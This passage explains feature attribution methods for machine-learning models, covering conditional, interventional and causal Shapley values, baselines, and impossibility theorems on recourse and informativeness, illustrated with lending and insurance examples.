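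Frye and colleagues measured the effect in a task where they knew why each case was unusual. In their artificial data, all 20 features of a normal case are noisy readings of the same hidden binary value, but the first five features of an outlier are noisy readings of the opposite value. Their model detected every outlier. They counted an explanation as correct if it gave the five largest attributions to those five features. Interventional values failed this test in a quarter of cases with the least noise and two-thirds with the most, because mixing features from different cases had itself created outliers. Conditional values failed far less often. Still, this test favours conditional values much as the loan test favoured interventional ones, because an explanation counts as correct if it describes a pattern in the data.

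A dishonest developer can exploit this weakness. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack on models that judge realistic inputs solely by a sensitive feature such as racial background. The attack changed the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, but this made the attribution for the sensitive feature disappear.

Some unusual inputs are still relevant. When a broken data feed fills a field with zeros, the lender's model receives combinations of values that were absent from its training data, and the engineer needs to know how the model handles them.

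Hiabu, Meyer and Wright conclude in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2023) that giving each feature a single number can't solve the problem. An explanation that uses only realistic inputs must rely on the correlations between features, so it can credit a feature that has no effect. They prefer to report each interaction separately. Rozenfeld thinks the conditional approach is wrong in principle, but regards impossible inputs as a practical difficulty that better data or models can reduce.

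Conditional values are also difficult to calculate in practice. With d features, an exact calculation needs the distribution of the absent features for each of up to 2ᵈ sets of present ones. Averaging over matching customers quickly becomes unreliable. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if no other customer shares any of the applicant's exact values, every set of one or more present features matches only her. Whichever feature comes first then gets the whole difference from the average score, so averaging over all orderings gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does.

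Software therefore has to estimate the missing distributions, and the attributions depend partly on how good those estimates are. In simulations, Olsen and colleagues got the most accurate results from methods that assumed roughly the right shape for the data. When the shape is unknown, they recommend either a generative model or a regression similar in form to the model being explained.

Researchers still disagree about which version of Shapley values to use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops another way to estimate it. But *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as a source of controversy. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes Shapley attributions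 at least name the version they used.

### When features affect each other

A third group of researchers objects that neither the interventional rule nor the conditional rule accounts for how features affect each other in the world. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Giving someone a degree can raise her seniority but can't change her age. When the interventional rule sets education, it changes neither seniority nor age. The conditional rule changes both, because graduates differ from other people in age as well as seniority.

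*Do-Shapley* values, which Jung and colleagues proposed, use a different value function:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(S = s) ]

Here Y is the outcome, or the model's prediction of it, and "do" means changing the features in S in the world and letting the consequences follow. Janzing and colleagues instead use "do" for changing the model's input fields, where changing one field does not affect the others.

In the example where f = x₁ and x₂ always equals x₁, the do-Shapley answer depends on why the features are equal. If x₂ causes x₁, setting x₂ also sets x₁, and each feature gets half the credit. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, setting x₂ doesn't change x₁, and x₁ gets all the credit. Because the data and the model are the same in every case, determining which answer is right also requires a diagram of what causes what.

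Under the do-Shapley version of the dummy axiom, a feature gets zero credit if it has no causal route to the outcome. A feature that the model doesn't use can still get credit if it affects one that the model does use. Other methods need only part of the causal diagram, including the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and asymmetric Shapley values, which give more credit to causes than to their effects.

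The original approach to do-Shapley could require a separate formula for every set of features, whereas Parafita and colleagues train one model of the whole causal system and use it for all of them. They also skip sets that must give the same value as one already calculated. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orderings, explaining one case took about 21 minutes, compared with 26 without these shortcuts. The time needed for an exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of features, and if the causal diagram is wrong, the attributions may be wrong too. To defend the attributions, a lender would first have to defend its view of how income, debt and missed payments affect each other.

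### Starting from the comparison

Merrick and Taly suggest choosing the baseline according to what the user wants to compare the prediction with. People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another, and the baseline represents the alternative they have in mind. If the refused applicant asks why she scored below average, the lender should compare her with all applicants, but if she asks why she was refused when others were accepted, it should compare her with people who just passed. Under the official commentary on US credit rules, lenders may use either comparison.

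The two baselines can produce different letters. Suppose the lender's model is a scorecard that adds up one term for each feature, so that completeness, dummy and linearity allow only one set of attributions for each baseline. Compared with the ordinary customer in the loan table, who scores 0.70, the refused applicant gets −0.18 for credit use and −0.10 for her missed payment. A customer who is identical to the ordinary one except for one missed payment scores 0.60 and just passes. Compared with that customer, the applicant still gets −0.18 for credit use but 0 for the missed payment, because both have missed one.

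Both comparisons are accurate. The missed payment helps explain why the applicant scored below an ordinary customer, but not why she was refused and the other woman accepted. If half of the people who just passed had missed one payment and the other half had missed none, averaging over the whole group would give −0.05, which doesn't match the result of comparing her with any one of them. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the individual comparisons as well as their average.

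Other users need other baselines. An engineer investigating a broken data feed could use the same customer's record from the day before the fault, so that only the fields that changed can get a nonzero attribution. For an applicant who wants to know what to change, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches her on everything she can't change, such as her age. Those features then get zero attribution, which keeps the advice practical but would hide a real reason for the refusal if the lender used the same attributions in its letter. A lender could also deliberately hide an awkward reason by comparing each applicant with people who share it, without violating any axiom. The lender should therefore choose the baseline before calculating any attributions, and state it alongside them.

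## Does a method that satisfies the axioms tell users how the model will behave?

The refused applicant uses 85% of her available credit, and her credit use has an attribution of −0.18. Even if the lender states its baseline and value function, she may want to know whether paying off some of the debt would raise her score. That is a *counterfactual question*, one about how the output would change if a feature had a different value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim, *PNAS*, January 2024) proves that a method can satisfy completeness and linearity and still leave her with an answer no better than a guess.

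Suppose the lender's model adds up one term for each feature. In one version, the term for credit use falls steadily by 0.18 between 30% and 85%, so any debt she pays off raises her score. In another, the term falls by 0.24 between 30% and 70% and then rises by 0.06 between 70% and 85%. Paying off debt would then lower her score at first, and her score would pass its current level only once her credit use fell below 60%. The attribution to credit use is −0.18 in both versions, because it depends only on the term's values at 30% and 85%.

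### One attribution, opposite advice

The same thing happens in models with a single feature t, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Each model below follows one straight line up to t = 0.5 and another after that, which continues past the input.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t throughout | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3t, then 2 − t | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
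| 2t, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 + t, then 2 − t | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With one feature, completeness requires that feature to get the whole difference in output, so every complete method gives the attributions in the table. For the second model, IG averages a slope of 3 over the first half of the line and −1 over the second half, which gives 1.

Raising the feature from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the attribution of 1 can't tell which model she is using. Knowing the prediction doesn't help, because both models output 1. The plain gradient distinguishes the models, since it is 1 for the first and −1 for the second.

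The other two models matter to an engineer who wants to know whether a prediction relies on a *spurious* feature, such as a watermark on a photograph. The feature has an attribution of 1 in the third model, although small changes to it don't affect the prediction, and an attribution of 0 in the fourth, where small changes do affect it.

### The user's question as a statistical test

Bilodeau and colleagues turn questions about a model's behavior into hypothesis tests. The user picks a feature j and a distance δ, and asks how the model behaves when that feature takes values between xⱼ − δ and xⱼ + δ. The recourse task tests whether the output rises or falls with the feature in this interval, and the spurious-feature task tests whether the output varies at all.

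Each task has two possible answers, "no" (the output doesn't vary near the input) and "yes" (it varies substantially). A *test* is any rule that takes the attributions and returns a probability of answering "yes". The rule can be as complicated as the user likes and can use the attributions of all the features.

Two numbers measure how good a test is:

- *Specificity* is the probability that the test answers "no" when "no" is correct.
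- *Sensitivity* is the probability that it answers "yes" when "yes" is correct. This is the statistical meaning of the word and has nothing to do with the sensitivity axioms.

Both are worst-case figures. If the test does well on most models where "yes" is correct but badly on one of them, its sensitivity is the figure for that one. A perfect test scores 1 on both. A coin that comes up "yes" with probability q has a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, so its two scores always add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any test that uses its attributions,

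specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No test can therefore have a higher total than a coin.

The first two models in the table prove this for the recourse task with one feature. Let "yes" mean that the output rises. Both models have an attribution of 1, so a test must return "yes" with the same probability q for both. The correct answer is "yes" for the first model and "no" for the second, so the sensitivity is at most q and the specificity is at most 1 − q.

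### Any behaviour with any attribution

The general proof constructs such pairs at will. Suppose we want a one-feature model that has slope s near the input and attribution A, where s and A can be any numbers we like. From t = 0.5 onwards, let the output be 1 + s(t − 1), which has the right slope and equals 1 at the input. Below 0.5, let it be

1 − A + (2A − s)t

The two lines meet at t = 0.5, and the output at the baseline is 1 − A, so the attribution is A. All four models in the table are built this way. The second, for example, has s = −1 and A = 1. With several features, we build one such function for each and add them up.

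That last step uses linearity, which Bilodeau and colleagues define more narrowly than most of the literature. Their version applies only to models that are sums of one-feature functions, and it requires each feature to get the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The usual axiom covers weighted sums of any models, but does not by itself prevent a method from attributing the credit-use term to income. The usual axiom and the dummy axiom together imply the narrow version, so the theorem covers IG, Baseline Shapley and interventional Shapley values.

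It doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which can credit a feature for a term that depends only on a correlated feature. But they do no better in the table, because a model with one feature has no other features to condition on.

The theorem also makes two assumptions. One is that the baseline can fall outside the interval the user asks about. The construction keeps the model unchanged inside the interval and alters it elsewhere to produce the required attribution, which works only if the model's behaviour outside the interval affects the attribution. If the baseline is a distribution of customers, only some of them need to lie outside the interval.

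The other assumption is that the class of possible models includes functions made of a few straight pieces. Neural networks with ReLUs easily satisfy this. For t above zero, the second model in the table needs only two ReLUs and can be written as 3 · ReLU(t) − 4 · ReLU(t − 0.5). According to Bilodeau and colleagues, for every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong, so a user can't avoid the problem by assuming that her model is as simple as it can be.

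### What the theorem does not rule out

The second assumption may not hold for a lender that knows enough about its model. If the lender knows the model is linear, it can divide a feature's attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline to get the exact slope, and use the slope to answer both questions.

Many lenders constrain their models so that the score never rises with credit use. An applicant then knows, without any attribution, that paying off debt can't lower her score. She still can't tell from the constraint whether paying it off would raise her score. The first and third models in the table both satisfy a constraint that the output never falls as t rises, and both have an attribution of 1, but only the first model's output changes with the feature near the input.

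The theorem also concerns only questions about the model's behaviour near the input. Attributions can still answer other counterfactual questions. In the first three models, the attribution of 1 correctly gives how much higher the output is at 1 than at 0. In a model that adds up one term per feature, an attribution of −0.18 for credit use means that the score would rise by exactly 0.18 if the applicant's credit use fell to the baseline's 30%. This does not hold when features interact, as the examples with products showed. An attribution that compares the input with a baseline is not wrong because it fails to describe small changes, but it is a mistake to read it as a slope.

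A test can be "no better than random guessing" in the theorem's sense and still sometimes be conclusive, because the theorem uses a worst-case measure. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the model uses the weekday anywhere, and she concludes that it does whenever the weekday's attribution is not zero. If the method satisfies dummy, she never concludes this wrongly, so the test's specificity is 1. But some models use the weekday even though its attribution is zero, so the worst-case sensitivity is 0. These add up to 1, the same total as for always guessing "no". Yet a nonzero attribution proves that the model uses the weekday, which a constant guess can't do. The theorem covers other questions, though, and for those a nonzero attribution isn't conclusive, since the third model has one for a feature that makes no difference nearby.

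### How often the attributions mislead in practice

A worst-case theorem doesn't show that the bad cases are common. How often they occur depends on the models and baseline we consider, as a small calculation shows.

In the model f(t) = at + bt², with a and b drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the slope at the input t = 1 is a + 2b. If the baseline is −1 half of the time and 1 the other half, the attribution is a, and its sign differs from the slope's in about 35% of draws. With a single baseline of 0.5, the attribution is 0.5a + 0.75b, and the signs differ in only about 4% of draws. A baseline near the input makes the attribution behave more like a slope, so any error rate depends heavily on the baseline the user chooses.

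Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on real data. They repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy, calculated SHAP and IG attributions for various features, and compared these with the network's actual behaviour. One recourse task, on wine-quality data, was to tell whether the output was rising or falling. Another task, on spurious features in the small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, was to tell whether the output was flat or varying.

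They plotted the results as *ROC curves*. A test might predict that the output rises whenever the attribution exceeds some cut-off. A low cut-off catches nearly all the cases where the output rises but also raises many false alarms, while a high one raises few false alarms but misses many of those cases. For every cut-off, the curve plots the share of rising cases caught against the share of other cases wrongly flagged as rising. Random guessing gives a diagonal line.

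SHAP and IG stayed near the diagonal, so tests based on them did no better than guessing. Some tests were right more than half of the time, but guessing can be too when the data are unbalanced. If the output rises in 80% of cases, someone who always answers "rising" is right 80% of the time without using the attributions.

The experiments used neural networks, whereas a lender might use a constrained tree model. But the results show that the failures also occur in functions that nobody designed to cause them.

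### Why local methods can fail too

The theorem doesn't cover local methods such as the plain gradient, which depends only on the model's behaviour right at the input and doesn't satisfy completeness. The gradient separated the first two models in the table because both are straight around the input. It would not have separated the first from

t − 0.001 · sin(2,000(t − 1))

which never differs from t by more than 0.001 but has a slope of −1 at the input. For any change large enough to matter, raising the feature helps, and here it is the gradient that points the wrong way, while IG gives an attribution very close to 1.

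*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025; last revised November 2026) develops this into a general theory. The theory starts with all the models the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. Learning the prediction for one input rules out some of these models, and learning the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is *informative* if it also rules out some combination of predictions for a finite set of other inputs that was still possible when the user knew only the prediction.

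By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and it remains uninformative if she also knows a limit on how steep the model can be. A tiny ripple in the model at the input can produce any permitted slope there without changing the outputs for the other customers. The gradient becomes informative if she also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change, because the slope at one point then constrains the output around it.

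Interventional SHAP depends on the model's behaviour over a wide region, but if the model may be a decision tree of any depth, one customer's attributions are uninformative about other customers' scores. The attributions depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with that customer. A deep enough tree can put each of the other customers in a separate tiny box that contains no such input. It can then give them any scores without changing the first customer's attributions.

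The same holds for sums of one-feature trees. This is perhaps the most surprising part of the result, because the axioms completely determine the attributions for such models. The attribution correctly describes the term at the applicant's own value but gives no information about the term at the neighboring value. Explaining any finite number of additional customers doesn't help either.

SHAP becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the tree's depth. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so a large enough sample exhausts them. In some cases, no tree of that depth can then match both the sample and the explanation.

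This reassurance is weaker than it sounds. For a tree of depth 20, the argument needs a sample of about a million customers to establish anything. A credit model that adds up 300 trees of depth 4 is equivalent to one tree with a depth of up to 1,200, for which the limit is useless in practice. The definition also requires only that the explanation exclude something, which need not be anything the applicant cares about. Günther and colleagues themselves call the condition necessary but not sufficient.

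The negative half also sets a strict standard, because it considers only conclusions that hold with certainty. Explanations might still make some conclusions highly probable. A clue that is usually right can be enough for an engineer looking for a bug, and Günther and colleagues accept this use. They object to uninformative explanations where people expect reliable ones, as in medicine or law.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling recipients more about the model by attaching a card to each explanation that states where it remains valid. One example card accompanies a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a similar input that would get a different decision, for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The explanation advises the applicant to open a savings account and put 100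 marks into it. The card adds that larger savings would work too, that the advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account, and that her housing makes no difference but a change of job might.

They designed a similar card for SHAP in medical diagnosis, which shows how stable the attributions are and whether they are connected to the prediction. For strongly interacting features, there may be no such connection to report. These cards would answer many of Bilodeau and colleagues' questions, but mostly through the statements added to the attributions. If a card for the second model in the table stated that the output falls as t rises above 0.5, the user would have her answer, and the attribution of 1 would add nothing. A provider could also get that answer without an attribution method, by running the model on changed copies of the input.

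### The axioms are not inconsistent

Bilodeau and colleagues prove their theorem for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, and they name SHAP and IG as two of them. If the two properties were incompatible, no such methods would exist and the theorem would apply to nothing. The paper's title can mislead readers on this point, because some well-known impossibility theorems do show that a list of desirable properties is contradictory. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misstates the theorem as proving that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

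Caraker and colleagues themselves prove that other properties are incompatible. Their result concerns rankings of features by importance to a whole model when some features are strongly correlated. Retraining a credit model with a different random seed can reverse the order of income and debt-to-income ratio, so a fixed ranking that places one above the other can't agree with every retrained model. They use "complete" to mean that a ranking has no ties, not that attributions add up.

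Sarpong and Commey make a milder version of the mistake. They cite the theorem as evidence of a trade-off in which "choosing a method is choosing which axioms to retain". The theorem doesn't establish that trade-off, because giving up an axiom doesn't ensure that a method answers the user's question, though the description may fit the choice between IG and Baseline Shapley. Occlusion gives up completeness, but in a model with one feature it still subtracts the output at the baseline from the output at the input. It therefore assigns an attribution of 1 in each of the first two models in the table, just as IG does. The gradient separates them because it measures the slope at the input, which is also why it fails to satisfy completeness.

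Taimeskhanov and Garreau summarise the theorem more accurately, saying that if we assume too little about the model, we can't conclude from a large positive attribution that the feature is important for the prediction.

### A real conflict between two properties

An older paper, *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), shows that completeness is incompatible with a property people may want. It considers models made of linear pieces, such as ReLU networks. Within one piece, the output is w · x + b, where w is the list of slopes and b is a constant. Srinivas and Fleuret call a method *weakly dependent* on the input if its attributions are the same everywhere within a piece, so that they depend only on w and b. The plain gradient has this property. It is attractive for someone who wants to know how the model responds to changes, because the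 response is the same throughout the piece.

A method that is complete in the usual sense can't always give the same attributions throughout one piece of a piecewise linear model. If the output changes as the input moves through the piece, the sum of the attributions must change too. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a much looser definition, under which a method is complete if some formula can use the attributions and the inputs to recover the output, or its difference from the baseline output. The formula needn't be a sum. For a linear model without a constant, even the gradient meets this definition, since multiplying each slope by its feature and adding the results gives the output.

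They prove that the conflict remains. With D features, a linear piece has D slopes and one constant, but a method returns only D numbers. Two different pieces must therefore share the same attributions, and no formula can recover both outputs from them. This argument assumes that the attributions vary continuously with the slopes and the constant. Without that assumption, a contrived code could pack two real numbers into one, though no practical method does this. The exceptions are ReLU networks without constant terms and cases where the input and the baseline lie on the same piece, because the constants don't matter there.

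Their example illustrates the conflict for IG. The model outputs x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. The baseline is (0, 0).

| Input | IG for x₁ | IG for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

At all three inputs, a small increase in x₁ raises the output three times as much as the same increase in x₂. Yet x₂ gets more credit at the first input, and the two features tie at the second. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, but the attributions are accurate as comparisons with the baseline. Two-thirds of the line from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ matters more. The attributions would still mislead a reader who wants to know what to change next.

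*Full gradients* include a slope for each feature and a term for each constant inside the network. Each term is the constant times the output's slope with respect to that constant. In a ReLU network, multiplying each feature by its slope and adding up the results and the constants' terms gives the output, so full gradients need no baseline. The feature slopes and the constants' terms are also the same throughout each linear piece.

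When we apply this method to the four models introduced at the start, each written with as few ReLUs as possible, the feature gets 1, −1, 0 and −1, which are the slopes, and the constants get 0, 2, 1 and 2. Each pair adds up to the output of 1. The first three models all get different attributions, while the second and fourth get the same ones because they are identical near the input.

A refused applicant can do little with the constants, though, because they are part of the lender's model, not her application. How the credit divides among them also depends on how the network is built, although their total does not. For images, Srinivas and Fleuret combine everything into a single map called *FullGrad*. They acknowledge that it, like any other map with one number per pixel, can't satisfy both properties.

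## Which axioms does each use of an explanation need?

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about using attributions to infer a model's behaviour near the input, but people also use attributions for other purposes. An axiom that an insurer needs may not matter to an auditor, and may prevent a refused applicant from getting valid advice.

### Accounting for a whole score

An insurer that sets premiums by a score may have to explain the whole difference between a customer's premium and the standard one. That requires completeness, because otherwise the explanation would omit part of the difference or count part of it twice. If the score comes from a decision tree, the insurer has to give up continuity to get completeness.

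The insurer also needs linearity. Kumar and colleagues show why with a rule that satisfies completeness, dummy and symmetry but not linearity. The rule gives unused features zero and divides the difference equally among the rest. Suppose the lender in the loan table uses a scorecard that adds up one term for each feature. Under this rule, income, credit use, the missed payment and the age of the account would each get a quarter of −0.25, or −0.0625. Income would get a negative attribution although it raised the applicant's score by 0.05.

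Linearity still looks less natural than the other axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", because the sum of two games doesn't mean much. Adding two models, however, often makes sense. For example, an insurer might add a score for theft to a score for accidents, and linearity lets it explain each score separately and add the attributions.

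Kumar and colleagues' main objection concerns models that multiply features. One example is x₁ · x₂ · x₃, where the features are independent and each averages zero. Averaging over any absent feature makes the product zero, so the output is nonzero only when all three are present, and each gets a third of it regardless of its own value. For the input (10, 0.1, 1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/3, even though raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output and raising the first by 0.1 would add only 1%.

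This objection is serious if the user wants to know which change would matter most. It is much weaker if the user wants to account for the output, because resetting any one feature to its average removes the whole output, so that comparison gives no reason to credit one feature more than another. IG with a baseline of zero also gives each feature 1/3. An insurer could choose a different split, or report the output of 1 as a joint effect of all three features, and the total would still be right.

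### Finding out whether a model uses a suspect feature

Suppose an auditor suspects that a lender's model uses age. As with the weekday, dummy makes a nonzero attribution from an exact method proof that the model uses the feature, but a zero doesn't prove that the model ignores it. For a linear model with independent features, Kumar and colleagues show that the Shapley value of a feature is

βᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

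where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient. If the average applicant is 45, a 45-year-old gets zero for age however large the coefficient is. An auditor who looked only at her explanation might clear a model that penalises everyone older.

The auditor can learn more by checking more applicants and by using as the baseline a copy of the applicant's record with only the age changed. If the two records have different scores, sensitivity (a) requires a nonzero attribution for age. With IG or Baseline Shapley, that attribution equals the difference between the scores, which the auditor could also get by running the model on both records and subtracting. A zero still shows only that the model gives this applicant the same score at these two ages.

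Sometimes an auditor already knows that a feature is connected with the decisions and wants to know how. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) simulated two sets of university admissions in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. In the fair set, 62% of men and 38% of women get in, only because more women apply to the more competitive department. In the unfair set, the rates are 64% and 36%, because men also benefit from referrals missing from the data. Ordinary Shapley values can't distinguish these cases, because they give gender some credit in models trained on either set.

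Asymmetric Shapley values keep completeness, dummy and linearity but drop symmetry, which lets the user give some orders of the features more weight than others. Here Frye and colleagues used only orders in which the department comes before gender. They also used conditional values and averaged the results over all applicants, so that gender's attribution measures how much accuracy it adds once the department is known. This attribution vanished for the fair set but not for the unfair one. Symmetry interferes with this test because it also requires orders in which gender comes first and is credited with the choice of department.

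Users can choose other feature orders to answer other questions. For a model that predicts income from census data, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, race and native country before features that these might influence, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order would cancel the benefits of the method. The user also decides which causal routes from a sensitive feature to the prediction are acceptable, so a lender could hide discrimination by putting a close substitute for gender first and calling it a legitimate reason.

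### Advising someone what to change

Dummy helps a little with recourse by keeping features that the model never uses out of the advice. Completeness and linearity don't ensure that the advice is right, as the models with equal attributions and opposite slopes showed. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no method can always give both continuous and valid advice. This limits the use of continuity, which otherwise seems more promising because two almost identical applicants should presumably get almost identical advice.

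Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method *recourse sensitive* if it gives valid advice to a person who can change her input by at most a distance δ. If some input within that distance would give her the result she wants, the attributions must point from her present input towards one such input. This definition is generous, because any direction that works will do and the size of the attributions doesn't matter. If no input within that distance would work, the attributions can be anything. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for any δ above zero, and for a wide range of goals, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

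One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. We can reduce this to one feature t, the brightness of the background minus the brightness of the person. Suppose the site accepts any picture with t ≤ −80 or t ≥ 80, and a user can change t by up to 120.

1. At t = −60, the user must lower t. She can easily get below −80, but raising t would take her only to 60. The attribution must therefore be negative.
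2. At t = 60, she must raise t for the same reason, so the attribution must be positive.
3. If the attribution varies continuously with t, it must be zero somewhere between −60 and 60.
4. Everyone between −60 and 60 can get a picture accepted by going one way or the other, but an attribution of zero points neither way. The method therefore fails at that point.

The argument applies however the method calculates its attributions, so a better formula can't avoid the problem. But the conflict depends on how much the user can change t. If she could change it by at most 50, nobody near the middle could succeed, and the attribution could be zero there. If she could change it by up to 160, raising it would work for everyone, and a method could always recommend that. The conflict arises when the range where lowering t works and the range where raising it works overlap, but neither contains the other.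 Here, lowering works for rejected pictures up to t = 40 and raising works from t = −40.

Fokkema and colleagues also tried existing methods on whole pictures. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods and one version of LIME gave useful advice. For another, each method gave every pixel the same attribution, which was zero for the gradient methods, slightly negative for SHAP and strongly positive for another version of LIME. None of these attributions helps, because making every pixel lighter or darker by the same amount leaves the contrast unchanged.

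They discuss several ways round the theorem:

- *Give up continuity.* A method can point to the nearest accepted input, as many counterfactual explanations do. This advice is always valid, but it jumps where two accepted inputs are equally near. With t = −1 the user should darken the background, and with t = 1 she should lighten it. Exact ties are rare, but many people may be close to one.
- *Restrict the model.* If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the nearest one is always unique and changes continuously. Linear models qualify when the user wants a particular decision, but adding one squared feature can be enough to lose the guarantee.
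- *Change the features.* If the site describes pictures by their contrast, ignoring which part is lighter, it can tell everyone to increase the contrast.
- *Give several options.* The site can list every direction that works. Users at −60, 0 and 60 would read "darker", "darker or lighter" and "lighter", and any two users with nearly the same t would have at least one option in common.

Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should come before continuity if a method can't have both. They find the last two solutions more appealing, although neither gives a single number for each original feature. A list of options also seems better for a refused applicant, because she knows which changes she can make.

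### Ranking the main reasons

A letter that lists the four main reasons for a refusal needs the right order, but its attributions don't need to add up as completeness requires. Kwon and Zou (2022) point out in *WeightedSHAP* that doubling every attribution violates completeness but leaves the order unchanged. However, completeness determines the weights behind the attributions as well as their scale. A feature has a separate average effect for each number of other features it joins, from none to all the rest. The Shapley value weights these averages equally because completeness requires it. Without completeness, any fixed set of weights satisfies the other axioms.

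WeightedSHAP tries several sets of weights and keeps the one that scores best on a measure the user chooses. Kwon and Zou measured how quickly a ranking recovers the prediction. They revealed the features one at a time, from the top of the ranking, and compared the average prediction given the revealed features with the actual prediction. In a simulation with 100 correlated features, the errors added up to 1.65 for the Shapley ranking and 0.77 for WeightedSHAP. They also compared the rankings on a fraud dataset by AUC, where 1 means that the model separates fraud from honest transactions perfectly. WeightedSHAP reached an AUC of 0.995 with its top 14 features, while the Shapley ranking never reached that level.

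WeightedSHAP can hardly do worse than Shapley values on the measure it optimises, because the Shapley weights are among those it tries. But that measure may not suit every use, such as giving a list of reasons for a score. One of Kwon and Zou's models is 1.5x₁ + x₂, where both features average zero and have a correlation of 0.6. For the input (−1, 2), the output is 0.5, which is above the average of 0. Someone who knew only x₁ would expect −2.1, and someone who knew only x₂ would expect 3.8. The conditional Shapley values are −2.7 for x₁ and 3.2 for x₂, so x₂ ranks first. But −2.1 is closer to 0.5 than 3.8 is, so by Kwon and Zou's measure x₁ is more influential and the Shapley order is wrong. A person who asks why a score is above average would hardly accept a feature that lowered it as the main reason. Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure and that different users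 may care about different things.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) object more fundamentally, in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, that a Shapley ranking can put features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. They define relevance through *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, and removing any feature from the set would lose that guarantee. A feature is irrelevant to a prediction if none of the prediction's abductive explanations include it.

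Suppose a lender scores applicants as follows and lends only to those who score 1. All four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| | Account not overdrawn | Account overdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| No previous loan | 0 | 0 |
| Previous loan | 1 | −3 |

An applicant with no previous loan and no overdraft scores 0, so the lender refuses her. Having no previous loan guarantees that score whatever the state of her account, so the account is irrelevant. Yet the account's Shapley value is +0.5, while the missing loan history gets 0.

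The average score is −0.5. If we first learn that her account isn't overdrawn, the expected score rises by 1 to 0.5, and the missing loan history then lowers it to 0. In the other order, the missing loan history raises the expected score from −0.5 to 0, and the account adds nothing. The account's average effect is 0.5, and the loan history's is 0 because its two effects cancel. The features are independent and the calculation is exact, so correlations and sampling error don't explain this result. If the lender explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, the loan history gets −0.375 and the account gets +0.125. The ranking is now right, but the account still gets credit even though it is irrelevant. Marques-Silva and Huang show that even the ranking can be wrong for yes-or-no classifiers.

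The two approaches measure different things. The Shapley value compares this applicant with all the others, and for many of them an overdraft matters a great deal. But Huang and Marques-Silva object in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) that they can't see any meaning the scores could have that wouldn't mislead decision-makers. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko's early promise that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets 0. The dummy axiom guarantees this only for a feature with no influence on any prediction, so an applicant who takes the promise literally will be misled.

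No method that is both linear and complete can provide the stronger guarantee. With two yes-or-no features, a linear method that gives zero to every irrelevant feature must make each attribution a fixed multiple of the change in output when that feature alone changes. The attributions then do not depend on the output for people who differ from the applicant in both features. But completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average, and the average does depend on the output for those people.

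Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva propose a fix in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. They now attribute the problem to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. One way to apply their idea is to give a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the same output and 0 if it doesn't. For a numerical score, outputs within a chosen tolerance count as the same. In the example, the missing loan history gets 1 and the account gets 0. With this value function, a feature gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant to the prediction.

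The repair changes what the axioms guarantee. The attributions add up to 1 instead of the difference in score, and the attributions for a sum of two models are no longer the sum of each model's attributions. A lender could use these attributions to rank its reasons but not to account for a score. Létoffé and colleagues also outline a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the known problems with almost no loss of speed.

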